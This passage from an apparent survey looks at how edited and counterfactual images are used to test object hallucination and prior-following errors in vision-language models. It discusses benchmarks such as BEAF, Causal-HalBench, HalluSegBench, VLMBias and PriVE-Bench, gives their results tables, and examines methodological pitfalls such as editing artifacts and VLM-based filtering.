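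Older VLMs were poor at this kind of checking. *EditInspector* (Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025) compared human judgements of 783 edits with those of several VLMs from 2023 to 2025. The best model was 70.3% accurate at judging whether an edit had followed its instruction. Removals, the edits needed to make an object absent, were especially hard for four of the models to judge, though GPT-4o judged 91% of them correctly.

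A program can check rendered scenes. VVRBench's verifier finds colored shapes in the pixels and applies fixed rules, such as checking whether the center of one shape is far enough below the center of another. Li and colleagues tested the verifier on every task. It had to accept a reference image drawn to satisfy the task, then reject the same image after they changed one of the task's requirements. For example, if all the pink triangles in the image were in one row, the changed task required that they not all be in one row. The verifier passed both tests on all 10,000 tasks and on 720 harder ones.

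Both tests are necessary, because a verifier that accepted everything would pass the first. But the reference images are clean drawings, so these tests don't show how accurate the verifier is on blurred or misshapen ones. On images from generators, an earlier version matched 454 of 508 clear human judgements (89.4%). The released version matches 481 of the same 508 (94.7%), but Li and colleagues had used those judgements to adjust it, so the lower figure is the fairer estimate for new images.

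### Did anything else change?

Ding and colleagues measure how much of the picture changed inside and outside the target object. A detector finds the object and a segmentation model outlines it, which gives a mask. For an added object the mask comes from the edited image, and for a changed or removed object it comes from the original. The program enlarges the mask slightly and aligns the two images, so that a small shift of the whole picture doesn't count as a change everywhere. It then marks each pixel as changed or unchanged, based on color, edges and local structure, and computes two shares:

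r_in = changed pixels inside the mask ÷ all pixels inside the mask

r_out = changed pixels outside the mask ÷ all pixels outside the mask

An edit passes if r_in is above 10% and r_out is below 30%. Ding and colleagues retry each failed edit once and discard it if it fails again. About 20% of the retried edits pass.

These limits are generous. Suppose the kitchen photograph has a million pixels and the closed door covers 100,000 of them. More than 10,000 pixels must change inside the mask, but almost 270,000 may change outside it, nearly three times the area of the door. The editor could remove a kettle and the image would still pass. Some tolerance is unavoidable, since an open door extends beyond the outline of the closed one and covers part of the floor. The check also doesn't measure whether the edit made the statement false. If the editor painted the door white but left it shut, the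 image would pass even though the statement was still true, so the statement has to be checked separately.

### Having people answer the question

Finally, people should answer the test question. In the oven example, each person would see only one version, without knowing whether it had been edited, and could answer "cannot tell". Someone who sees both versions side by side knows where to look and may accept a change that is hardly visible in the single image the model will get. The tester keeps the pair if people agree that the answer is yes for the closed door and no for the open one.

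Kim and colleagues had people check the edit and the answer to the question for every photograph in which the editor had recolored or removed an object. In a separate test with 100 questions of each type, people still made mistakes, answering 93% correctly on differences in state and 97% on missing or added objects. A model's score on such a benchmark should be compared with these figures rather than with 100%.

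### Traces of editing

The main objection to edited images is that a model may react to traces of the editing rather than to the changed state. Yosef and colleagues found that 85% of the edits they examined followed the instruction, but 38% had significant artifacts and another 57% had mild ones. In one example, the editor turned teardrop-shaped holes into stars as requested, but also added a shadow and a thick gray line. People found an average of six differences per edit. Newer editors may do better, but the problem remains as long as only the negative images are edited, because the traces then appear only in images for which the correct answer is "no".

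Traces of editing can raise or lower the score. Leftover parts of a removed object, such as the cat's tail in BEAF, can make the test too hard. A smooth patch or an unusually sharp new object may make it too easy by drawing attention to the place the question is about. The image format can also differ, because CW-Bench's editor always returns an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

Results from CW-Bench suggest that edited images can be easier than real ones. All four models in this table did better on the edited images, although the questions were the same.

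| Model | Correct on originals | Correct on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 70.0% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 54.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 62.0% | 79.5% |

The figures show that the two halves of the test were not equally difficult, but they can't separate the possible causes. Traces are one possible explanation. The VLM that planned the edits also avoided details that are hard to see, and the VLM that checked them removed unclear results. Some of the original answers may be wrong too.

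Kim and colleagues tested whether their editor affects scores. They took about 1,000 unedited pairs and had the editor rebuild one image in each without changing what it showed. Accuracy was 60.6% on both the real and the partly rebuilt pairs. When a model described the differences in free text, another model graded 26.3% of the descriptions as correct for the real pairs and 27.3% for the partly rebuilt ones.

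This is good evidence that the editor's general style did not make the questions easier or harder on average. It is weaker evidence about negative images. Rebuilding a picture removes nothing, so it leaves no shadow without its object and no filled-in patch. It also doesn't change the correct answer, so detecting it doesn't help a model. If only the negatives in a set are edited, a model could score well by answering no to every edited picture. The models also compared two images instead of judging one, and the averages can be equal even if some questions became easier and others harder.

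Another control is to repeat the test with images from a second editor. Ding and colleagues measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer and explanation both fitted the edited image. With one language model as judge, the share was 61% for images from Gemini's editor and 60% for images from FLUX.2 Max. With another judge, which also chose what to edit, the shares were 53% and 54%. The editor mattered less than the judge, but two editors can still leave similar traces in their images.

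The best remedy is to pass the positive image through the same editor as well. For the oven, the tester would ask the editor to redraw the closed door as a closed door, with the same settings and output size as for the open one. Both versions then carry the marks of the editor, and the state of the door is the main remaining difference. If the tester keeps the untouched photograph too, two effects can be separated:

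effect of editing = P(yes | original) − P(yes | redrawn closed door)

effect of the state = P(yes | redrawn closed door) − P(yes | open door)

Suppose a model answers yes for 95% of the originals, 88% of the redrawn closed doors and 40% of the open ones (the numbers are invented). Editing alone accounts for 7 points of the drop, and the change from closed to open accounts for 48. Comparing only the originals with the open doors would attribute all 55 points to the model's perception of the door.

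Redrawing a closed door is easier than opening it, so the two edits may still leave unequal traces. The tester can reduce this problem by also starting from photographs of open ovens and having the editor close them. An edited image is then as likely to be positive as negative, so recognising the editor's work no longer helps the model.

A question about something the edit did not change is also useful. If the answer to "Is there a kettle on the stove?" changes after the door opens, the model has reacted to something irrelevant. Sun and colleagues include such questions, and their models scored between 60% and 74% on them. A wrong answer can also be an ordinary mistake, so the tester needs to compare it with the model's answer on the original image.

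### When a VLM filters the test

Checking thousands of images by hand is expensive, so researchers often use a VLM to check them instead. If they then use the images to test VLMs, the VLM that checked them may share the weaknesses that the test is supposed to reveal.

Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *VisionFoundry*, show what such a filter gets wrong. They generated images from prompts to train VLMs, turned each question and its answer into a statement, and asked Gemini 3 Pro whether the image matched it. The filter accepted a picture for the statement that a sailboat's bow pointed left, though it pointed right. It rejected a correct picture of a forklift facing the camera. The researchers checked all 140 images from one run by hand:

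| | Image correct | Image wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter accepted | 99 | 1 |
| Filter rejected | 10 | 30 |

The accepted set was 99% correct, which is better than POPE's original labels. But the run contained only 31 wrong images, too few to establish how often the filter accepts one. The filter was also prompted to ignore minor details, which would be a poor rule when the detail being tested is small, such as a missing bolt.

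If the filter accepts an image of a closed oven that was meant to be open, the test marks a model wrong for correctly answering "yes, closed" and gives credit to a model that makes the same mistake as the filter. Wrong rejections also distort the test by removing valid images that VLMs find difficult. They are harder to notice because they leave the remaining labels correct.

Suppose a tester has 100 valid negative images and a VLM wrongly answers yes to 30 of them. If the same VLM filters the set by answering the test question, it removes those 30, and its false-yes rate falls from 30% to zero on the remaining 70, provided it gives the same answers again. If a related model wrongly answers yes to 25 of the original 100, and 20 of those 25 are removed, its rate falls from 25% to 7% (5 of 70), even though neither model has improved.

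Zhou and colleagues also let a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, filter the images for its own training. It still improved on all five perception benchmarks, for example from 66.0% to 75.2% on questions about depth and distance. That result doesn't justify self-filtering for tests, because training can tolerate some bad examples. In a smaller experiment, leaving out the filter lowered results by only 0.3 to 2.6 points on five benchmarks. In a test, every wrong label directly affects the score, and every wrongly rejected image is one the model might have gotten wrong.

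A VLM can still do the first sorting, preferably one unrelated to the models under test. People should then check both the accepted and the rejected images and put back any valid ones the VLM rejected. In Zhou and colleagues' run, that would have restored 10 of the 109 correct images.

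## What happens when the object asked about is removed or replaced?

BEAF (BEfore-AFter) uses the same 500 photographs as POPE and adds 1,727 edited versions, about 3.5 per photograph. Moon and colleagues made each version by removing every object of one kind from a photograph. Together, the originals and edited images give 26,118 image-question pairs, all in POPE's format.

The editing had three stages. First, SAM, a segmentation model, outlined the object, because MSCOCO's own outlines often miss parts of it, and LaMa, an inpainting model, filled a slightly enlarged outline with background. Next, people sorted the results, because SAM doesn't include shadows and some fillings looked wrong. Finally, annotators repaired images by hand where a shadow, an afterimage or a fragment such as a cat's tail revealed the removed object.

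### Four measures for a pair of answers

When the question is about the removed object, the correct answer is yes before the edit and no after it. A model can answer such a pair in four ways:

| Measure | Answer before removal | Answer after removal |
|---|---|---|
| True understanding (TU) | yes | no |
| Ignorance (IG) | no | yes |
| Stubbornness, positive (SB_p) | yes | yes |
| Stubbornness, negative (SB_n) | no | no |

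Each measure is the percentage of pairs with that pattern, for example

TU = 100 × (pairs answered yes, then no) ÷ (all pairs about a removed object)

The four add up to 100, and TU is the pair score. The hit rate is TU + SB_p and the false-yes rate is IG + SB_p, so the hit rate minus the false-yes rate is TU − IG. POPE cannot measure this difference for a single scene.

The fourth measure in the original list, after TU, IG and stubbornness as a whole, is indecision (ID). It covers questions about things the edit did not touch, for which the correct answer stays the same:

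ID = 100 × (pairs with exactly one correct answer) ÷ (all pairs about something else)

A model that always says yes has an ID of zero, so a low ID means little without a high TU.

### Results on BEAF

The models Moon and colleagues tested are now several generations old. All figures are percentages, and the last column covers every question in BEAF.

| Model | TU | IG | SB_p | SB_n | ID | Yes before → after removal | Accuracy |
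|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 24.3 | 0.2 | 72.0 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 96.4 → 72.2 | 74.9 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 11.1 | 0.3 | 84.4 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 95.5 → 84.7 | 71.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 32.6 | 0.1 | 61.3 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 93.9 → 61.4 | 79.7 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.5 | 0.6 | 51.3 | 14.6 | 5.2 | 84.8 → 51.9 | 82.0 |
| Shikra-7B | 52.7 | 0.4 | 31.2 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 83.9 → 31.6 | 84.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 24.6 | 0.0 | 72.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 96.7 → 72.1 | 69.1 |

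On BEAF, LLaVA-v1.5-13B had an accuracy of 74.9% but answered correctly for both images in only 24.3% of pairs. The gap looks larger than it is because "no" is the correct answer to 68% of BEAF's questions, many of them about objects that were never in the scene. A model that always answered no would have an accuracy of 68%. On questions about removed objects alone, LLaVA-v1.5-13B's accuracy was about 62%, the average of 96.4% before removal and 27.8% after.

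TU also needs to be read together with IG. Random guessing would give a TU of 25%, slightly above LLaVA-v1.5-13B's, and an IG of 25%. LLaVA-v1.5-13B's IG was 0.2%, so when its answer changed, it almost always changed in the right direction. The object's presence did affect its answers, though removing the object usually wasn't enough to turn a yes into a no.

Shikra did best. Its developers trained it to locate objects, which Moon and colleagues suggest may help it judge whether an object is there. It also missed 16% of the objects in the original photographs, so part of its lead may come from a weaker tendency to answer yes. Shikra had no such advantage in free descriptions of the images, where 77.0% of its answers mentioned a hallucinated object, compared with 72.3% for LLaVA-v1.5-13B.

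POPE counts a yes as correct whenever the object is present, even if the model would also say yes without it, so a correct yes can be weak evidence that the model recognized the object. LLaVA-v1.5-13B said yes to nearly all the objects that were present, and in three quarters of those cases it said yes again after the object was gone (72.0 ÷ 96.3). That share was 37% for Shikra and 88% for InstructBLIP-13B.

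### Other removal tests

*Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on a larger set. Its benchmark, ROHE, has 5,504 image pairs, selected by hand so that no visible remains of the object were left. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 99.9% of the questions about the originals correctly, but had a pair score of 27.5%. InstructBLIP-13B again did worst, at 9.3%. The best of the 13 models, Monkey-Chat, reached 68.2%, although it found only 86.0% of the objects in the originals.

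The results varied greatly by type of object. LLaVA-1.5-13B's pair score was 62% for people and 58% for animals, but 9% for sports equipment and 8% for appliances. Part of the difference may be because a kitchen makes an oven likely, while few scenes make a cat likely. Size and visibility may also contribute. He and colleagues also used LaMa, so the agreement with BEAF does not rule out that traces left by this editor affected the results.

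An easier method is to cover the object with a black patch. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with 500 photographs from MSCOCO's training set, which many VLMs were trained on. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered no for 49.0% of the covered objects, Qwen2-VL-2B for 94.2%, and the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B for only 64.2%. A yes can be a sensible guess about what is hidden, as with Lan and colleagues' black rectangles, so the larger model's lower score may not be a failure.

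Some removal tests are built to be as hard as possible, so their scores don't estimate how often models err in general. In *HII-DPO*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) masked objects in photographs and had several VLMs describe each result ten times. They built a benchmark from about 800 images for which every model mentioned the missing object in at least five descriptions. These images show which objects models tend to mention when they are absent, such as a sink in a kitchen or a train on a railway. But if the models used to select the images have a high error rate on the benchmark, that is partly a result of the selection.

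### Newer models on BEAF

*See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, November 2026) reported BEAF results for two more recent open models. At high image resolution, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered no for 82.1% of the removed objects and InternVL3.5-8B for 61.9%, so their false-yes rates were about 18% and 38%, compared with 72% for LLaVA-v1.5-13B. Progress has been uneven, since InternVL3.5-8B still had a higher false-yes rate than Shikra.

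Ding and colleagues also had the models draw a box around every instance of the object. They looked at pairs in which a model drew a box on the original image but none on the edited one. At low resolution, Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer in 91.5% of those pairs and InternVL3.5-8B in 76.0%.

Most of the errors occurred when a model still drew a box after the object was removed. In those cases, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 46.7% of the time and InternVL3.5-8B only 8.4%. Many of these "ghost boxes" were where the object had been. The models may have predicted the object from the rest of the scene or reacted to traces of the inpainting. Comparing ghost boxes with boxes drawn on a patch of background that LaMa had redrawn, where no object had ever been, would help to separate the two explanations.

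Reasoning step by step before answering lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 86.5% to 81.6% at high resolution, on a subset of questions about removed objects and their originals. In one case, the model inferred that a horse must be present because a police officer was mounted. The officer's pose is weak evidence that a horse is visible, but a rider left in position is the same kind of clue as the cat's tail.

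### Replacing an object and asking about its neighbors

If a model expects certain objects to appear together, changing one object should also affect its answers about the others. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this in *Causal-HalBench*, which has 757 MSCOCO photographs and 1,387 edited versions. Each edited version replaces an object with one that rarely appears in those surroundings, such as a bear in place of a person on skis.

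Gemini chose each replacement from a list of unlikely objects and described the new scene, and an inpainting model drew it. People then removed poor results. The benchmark asks three types of question:

- A context question is about a related object that stays in the picture, such as the skis. The correct answer is yes for both images.
- An absent-object question is about something that often accompanies the replaced object but is in neither image, such as a snowboard. The correct answer is no for both.
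- An inserted-object question is about the new object, here the bear. It applies only to the edited image, and the correct answer is yes.

None of these asks whether the person is still there. Instead, the first two measures record how much the replacement changes the accuracy of answers that should stay the same:

CAC = accuracy on context questions, original − edited

AAC = accuracy on absent-object questions, edited − original

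CHR = 1 − accuracy on inserted-object questions

The abbreviations stand for contextual accuracy change, absent accuracy change and counterfactual hallucination rate. CAC and AAC are in percentage points, and all other figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Context questions, original → edited | Absent objects, original → edited | CAC | AAC | CHR | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
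| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 90.9 → 86.4 | 81.1 → 82.2 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 85.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 82.8 → 79.2 | 94.8 → 95.0 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 14.4 | 87.0 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 91.0 → 85.6 | 75.2 → 85.4 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4 | 84.4 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 89.8 → 86.6 | 78.1 → 80.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 14.9 | 83.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 88.9 → 86.1 | 72.4 → 79.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3 | 78.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 81.8 → 77.9 | 93.7 → 94.0 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 14.4 | 86.6 |
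| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0 → 68.2 | 97.6 → 98.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1 → 75.5 | 91.0 → 92.5 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9 → 73.8 | 87.4 → 87.7 | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 86.1 |

When asked about absent objects, Kimi-VL-A3B wrongly answered yes 24.8% of the time with the original photographs and 14.6% of the time once the related object was gone. InternVL2.5-8B also improved, but by less. The related object seems to have prompted many of these two models' wrong answers. For most of the other models, the effect was less than two percentage points.

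CHR is harder to interpret because, although it is called a hallucination rate, it measures how often a model misses an object that is present. A model that tends to answer "no" will therefore have a higher CHR. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 27.3% of the inserted objects, but it also missed about 30% of the context objects. Seven of the nine models found the inserted object more often than the context object in the same edited images, so an unlikely object was not especially hard for them to report.

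Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, may be more susceptible to learned associations. The table weakly supports this, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B has the lowest CAC and one of the lowest AACs. They also say the scores follow a similar trend to POPE, but InternVL2.5-8B had the highest POPE accuracy of the seven open models (88.7%) and the lowest on Causal-HalBench.

### What the edit is meant to isolate

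The benchmark's reasoning is based on a causal diagram with four elements: the image X, the question Q, the answer Y and the co-occurrence pattern C (which objects tend to appear together). Arrows from X and Q to Y represent the intended process, in which the model answers the question from the image. An arrow from C to X shows that skis and people often appear in the same photographs, and an arrow from C to Y represents the model's learned association between them.

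The image and the answer are therefore connected by a second route, X ← C → Y. In an ordinary skiing photograph, both routes lead to the answer that a person is present. Replacing the person with a bear breaks the usual link between the pattern and the image. In causal notation, do(X = x′) means setting the image to an edited version x′ rather than observing whatever a photographer happened to capture. The effect of the edit is

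E[Y | do(X = x′), Q] − E[Y | X, Q]

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so each term is simply an accuracy. AAC is this difference for absent-object questions, and CAC is the same difference for context questions with the sign reversed.

An ideal edit would change only the person. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that inpainting can blend badly into the background or damage neighboring objects. For instance, if the mask around a skier covers part of the skis, the skis become harder to recognize, which raises CAC even for a model with no learned associations. Most CAC values are below 6 points, so such damage could account for much of the effect. Using CLIP, the researchers found that the edited region matched the new object better than the old one, but that check does not cover the skis.

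All nine models in the table answered yes less often on the edited images, both for context objects and for absent ones. The loss of a related object could explain this, but so could a general tendency to answer no when an image looks strange. Asking about an object unrelated to the replaced one would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Marking the pixels of an object that has been swapped

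Some VLMs can mark the pixels that match a description. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, these marks show what in the picture the model mistook for a missing object. *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (Li, Juvekar and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalluSegBench to test these models. The benchmark has 3,673 image pairs, 1,739 of them for testing. In each pair, GPT-4o's image generator replaced an object with a similar one, such as a blue bus with a yellow taxi, and people reviewed the results.

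Each pair gives four tasks:

| | Mark the bus | Mark the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Image with the bus | Mark it | Mark nothing |
| Image with the taxi | Mark nothing | Mark it |

The top right cell is a negative question about the original photograph, and the bottom left cell is a negative image with the original question. The benchmark thus compares the two methods on the same scenes. When the model should mark nothing, the Confusion Mask Score (CMS) measures how much it marked anyway:

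CMS = (3 × wrongly marked pixels on the other object + wrongly marked pixels elsewhere) ÷ (3 × all pixels of the other object)

Suppose the taxi covers 10,000 pixels, and a model asked to mark the bus marks 8,000 of those pixels and 1,500 pixels of road. Its CMS is (3 × 8,000 + 1,500) ÷ (3 × 10,000) = 0.85. A model that marks nothing scores 0, and one that marks exactly the taxi scores 1.

A second measure, ΔIoU, uses the overlap between two areas divided by their combined area (intersection over union, IoU). It takes the model's overlap with the correct object in the original task and subtracts its overlap with the other object when it should have marked nothing. Higher is better. These are the results for short descriptions such as "front zebra":

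| Model | CMS, negative question | CMS, negative image | ΔIoU, negative question | ΔIoU, negative image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| LISA-13B | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| PixelLM-7B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| PixelLM-13B | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| GLaMM-7B | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Seg-Zero | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| VisionReasoner | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
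| SESAME-7B | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| RobustSeg | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Eight of the nine models did worse on the negative image than on the negative question, as measured by CMS. These include RobustSeg, which Li and colleagues trained on both. They conclude that changing the image causes more errors than changing the text. The ΔIoU results support this less clearly, since three models did better on the negative image and one did about equally well on both.

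The gap may come partly from the outlines. Existing datasets supplied those for the original photographs, while an automatic tool drew those for the edited images, and an outline that is too small raises CMS. The generator may also have contributed by changing other parts of the scene. A model that marks a taxi when asked for a bus may be confusing two similar vehicles rather than filling in an object that the scene suggests. Some models hardly ever decline to mark something. On another benchmark with false descriptions, LISA-7B, Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner judged whether the object was present with about 51% accuracy.

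### Removing only a part

An image editor can also remove only part of an object, such as an airplane's engines. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 118 photographs of objects with missing parts, edited most of them with Nano Banana 2 and checked them by hand. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. For the original photographs, either of the first two answers counted as correct.

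| Model | Correct on originals | Edited: not visible (correct) | Edited: hard to see | Edited: clearly visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.9% | 75.4% | 1.7% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96.6% | 70.3% | 2.5% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 24.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8% | 58.5% | 9.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 57.6% | 16.9% | 25.4% |
| GLM 4.6V | 94.1% | 52.5% | 0.8% | 46.6% |
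| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.9% | 49.2% | 24.6% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1% | 48.3% | 22.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8% | 47.5% | 0.8% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 44.1% | 39.8% | 16.1% |

Every model, including large commercial ones, did far worse after the removal, so the problem is not limited to the small open models that most removal tests use. But with 118 images, each score has a margin of error of roughly eight or nine points, so most of the ranking is uncertain.

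The models' ranking also depends on how one counts "hard to see" answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest correct answers, but it was also the least likely to call a missing part clearly visible. Qwen 3.5 Flash called the missing part clearly visible in more than half of the images. A yes-or-no test would not distinguish hesitant errors from confident ones.

Guo and colleagues argue that models find a missing essential part harder than a missing object that usually appears in the scene, because an object without an essential part, such as an airplane without engines, is so unusual. Their evidence is that Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.0% on an existing hallucination benchmark and 70.3% on theirs. But the two benchmarks use different pictures and questions, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the missing part being essential. A direct test would compare removing an essential part with removing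 an optional part of similar size from the same object.

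## Do models report what they see when it contradicts what is usual?

An expectation can come from general knowledge as well as from the surrounding scene. Because dogs normally have four legs, a model can give the right number for almost any photograph of a dog without counting. To test whether it counts, a tester edits the image so that the usual answer is wrong, for example by adding a fifth leg, and then asks how many legs the dog has.

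"Five" is now correct. "Four" is a prior-following error, a wrong answer that matches what is usually true. (A prior is what one expects before looking at the evidence.) "Six" is simply wrong. The main measure is

prior-following error rate = answers that match the usual but false answer ÷ all answers about altered images

If the question is "Does this dog have four legs?", the altered picture is a negative image, and a model that follows its prior will wrongly answer yes. Asking for the number of legs instead has one advantage, because a model cannot answer "four" out of a habit of saying yes.

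### Extra legs and extra stripes

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLMBias, which covers seven domains. For the animals, one model listed 100 well-known species, and an image generator drew each from the side and then added a leg. People reviewed the results and kept 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five, for a total of 91 animals. Image generators also altered the logos, while programs drew the images for the other five domains. VLMBias has 1,392 images, made up of 464 different pictures in three sizes each.

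The table gives averages for five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. For the illusions, it covers only the altered half of the images.

| Domain | What changed | Images | Correct | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 273 | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car and shoe logos | Number of stripes, circles or other parts | 207 | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 120 | 9.3% | 88.9% |
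| Chess and Chinese chess | One piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 84 | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | Shapes redrawn so that the known answer is false | 198 | 23.7% | 76.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.4% | 43.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet miscounted the legs of every altered animal, yet all five models had correctly answered every question about 66 ordinary pictures. The benchmark's published average accuracy is 17.05%, but that includes the unaltered illusions. Without them, it would be about 13%.

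The grids show that an expectation can also come from the picture itself. Nobody knows from experience how many dots belong in a given cell, but the models often gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested. On the illusions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from the other models. It answered correctly on 65.9% of the altered versions but 42.7% of the originals, so it seems to have favored the less familiar answer rather than compared the shapes.

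Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" All five models correctly said yes to every original image, a hit rate of 100%. For the altered images, where the answer is no, they were right only 25.1% of the time, so their false-yes rate was about 75%.

### Models released since then

GPT-5 scored 30.7% on VLMBias and Grok-4 scored 17.7%. Most of GPT-5's gain came from chess pieces, where it was right 84.7% of the time, but it counted the legs correctly for only 4.8% of the altered animals.

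*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test of more recent models. It has 554 image pairs, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, covering 379 subjects. An image generator made both versions, and people checked every pair. The main questions offer four numbers to choose from. Alzahrani and colleagues left out yes-or-no questions because the models' tendency to answer yes would have affected the results.

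On average, 16 models chose correctly for 91.6% of the ordinary images and 49.5% of the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. The open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%) scored higher on altered images than both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The models produced these scores without step-by-step reasoning. Turning reasoning on for four open models raised their average on altered images by 3.8 points.

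People scored 98.9% and 97.5% on the same pictures. These scores use the majority vote of 25 people per image, which cancels out individual mistakes. A single viewer would probably score a little lower, but the gap between people and the models is far too large for this to change the comparison.

The higher scores on CounterCount are weak evidence of progress since VLMBias, because the two benchmarks use different subjects and accuracy varies widely by subject. Models answered correctly for 82% of altered houses and other buildings but only 20% of altered bugs. They also gave the usual number more often when the editor had removed a part, such as one of four legs (about two thirds of cases), than when it had added parts (22% to 36%). Missing parts thus seem harder to notice than extra ones, which fits the poor results on airplanes without engines.

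Findings conflict on whether larger models are more likely to report what is usual instead of what the image shows. On VLMBias, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the usual answer 67.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the 7B version, and the larger of two Pixtral models also gave it more often. Vo and colleagues suggest that larger models have memorized more and so have stronger priors. In CounterCount, however, larger models made fewer prior-following errors in every open model family except Gemma-3.

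### PriVE-Bench: beyond counting

PriVE-Bench extends the design to other properties. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected original images from the web, image generators and a public set of brain scans, and made 1,469 altered images for the evaluation. An original can have several altered versions, such as one with a new color and another with a new logo layout.

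The brain scans needed a different method. An MRI scanner can record the same slice of a brain in several modes, which give tissue different brightness. Sun and colleagues took two such recordings, A and B, and copied the tumor region from one into the other. If M is 1 inside the tumor and 0 elsewhere, then for each pixel

altered image = (1 − M) × A + M × B

The model has to judge whether the tumor region fits the mode of the surrounding tissue. It does not have to diagnose anything, and no real scanner would produce such a picture. The researchers made 2,502 of these images and used a balanced sample of 250.

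Each case comes with yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open questions. A program scores the multiple-choice answers, and a language model scores the rest by comparing them with written descriptions of the correct and the usual answer, without seeing the image. Each answer counts as correct, biased (the model wrongly gave the usual answer) or other, which includes vague and contradictory replies. Technical failures do not count.

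| Model | Originals: correct | Altered: correct | Altered: prior-following | Altered: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | 66.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | 0.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% | 3.8% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 59.7% | 2.7% |
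| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | 53.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | 8.4% |

All eight models did much worse on the altered images, and most of their wrong answers were the usual ones. The averages hide large differences between domains:

| Domain | Altered images | Originals: correct | Altered: correct | Altered: prior-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected part removed | 160 | 84.2% | 52.8% | 43.3% |
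| Number of parts or objects changed | 256 | 83.1% | 17.0% | 77.9% |
| Fashion logos and patterns | 455 | 66.1% | 29.5% | 68.4% |
| Features of common objects | 348 | 85.7% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Tumor region from another MRI mode | 250 | 53.4% | 34.6% | 59.2% |

The models again struggled most with counting. GPT-5's score fell from 93.2% on the original counting images to 15.1% on the altered ones. On common objects, its score rose from 72.6% to 85.1%, so it did not favor the usual answer in every category.

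The scans are weak evidence that models report what they expect instead of what they see, because the models were right about only half of the original scans. Gemma-3-12B did better on the altered scans (66.8%) than on the originals (31.1%), as we would expect if it calls most scans inconsistent. Models also got a third of the questions about the original fashion images wrong, so some of their errors on the altered images probably have nothing to do with expectations.

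Sun and colleagues take the small share of "other" answers as a sign that the errors are systematic, but this argument doesn't work for yes-or-no questions. The only clear wrong answer to those questions is the usual one, so a model guessing at random would have a prior-following error rate of about 50%. The drop in performance from original to altered images is better evidence, since random guessing would not produce one.

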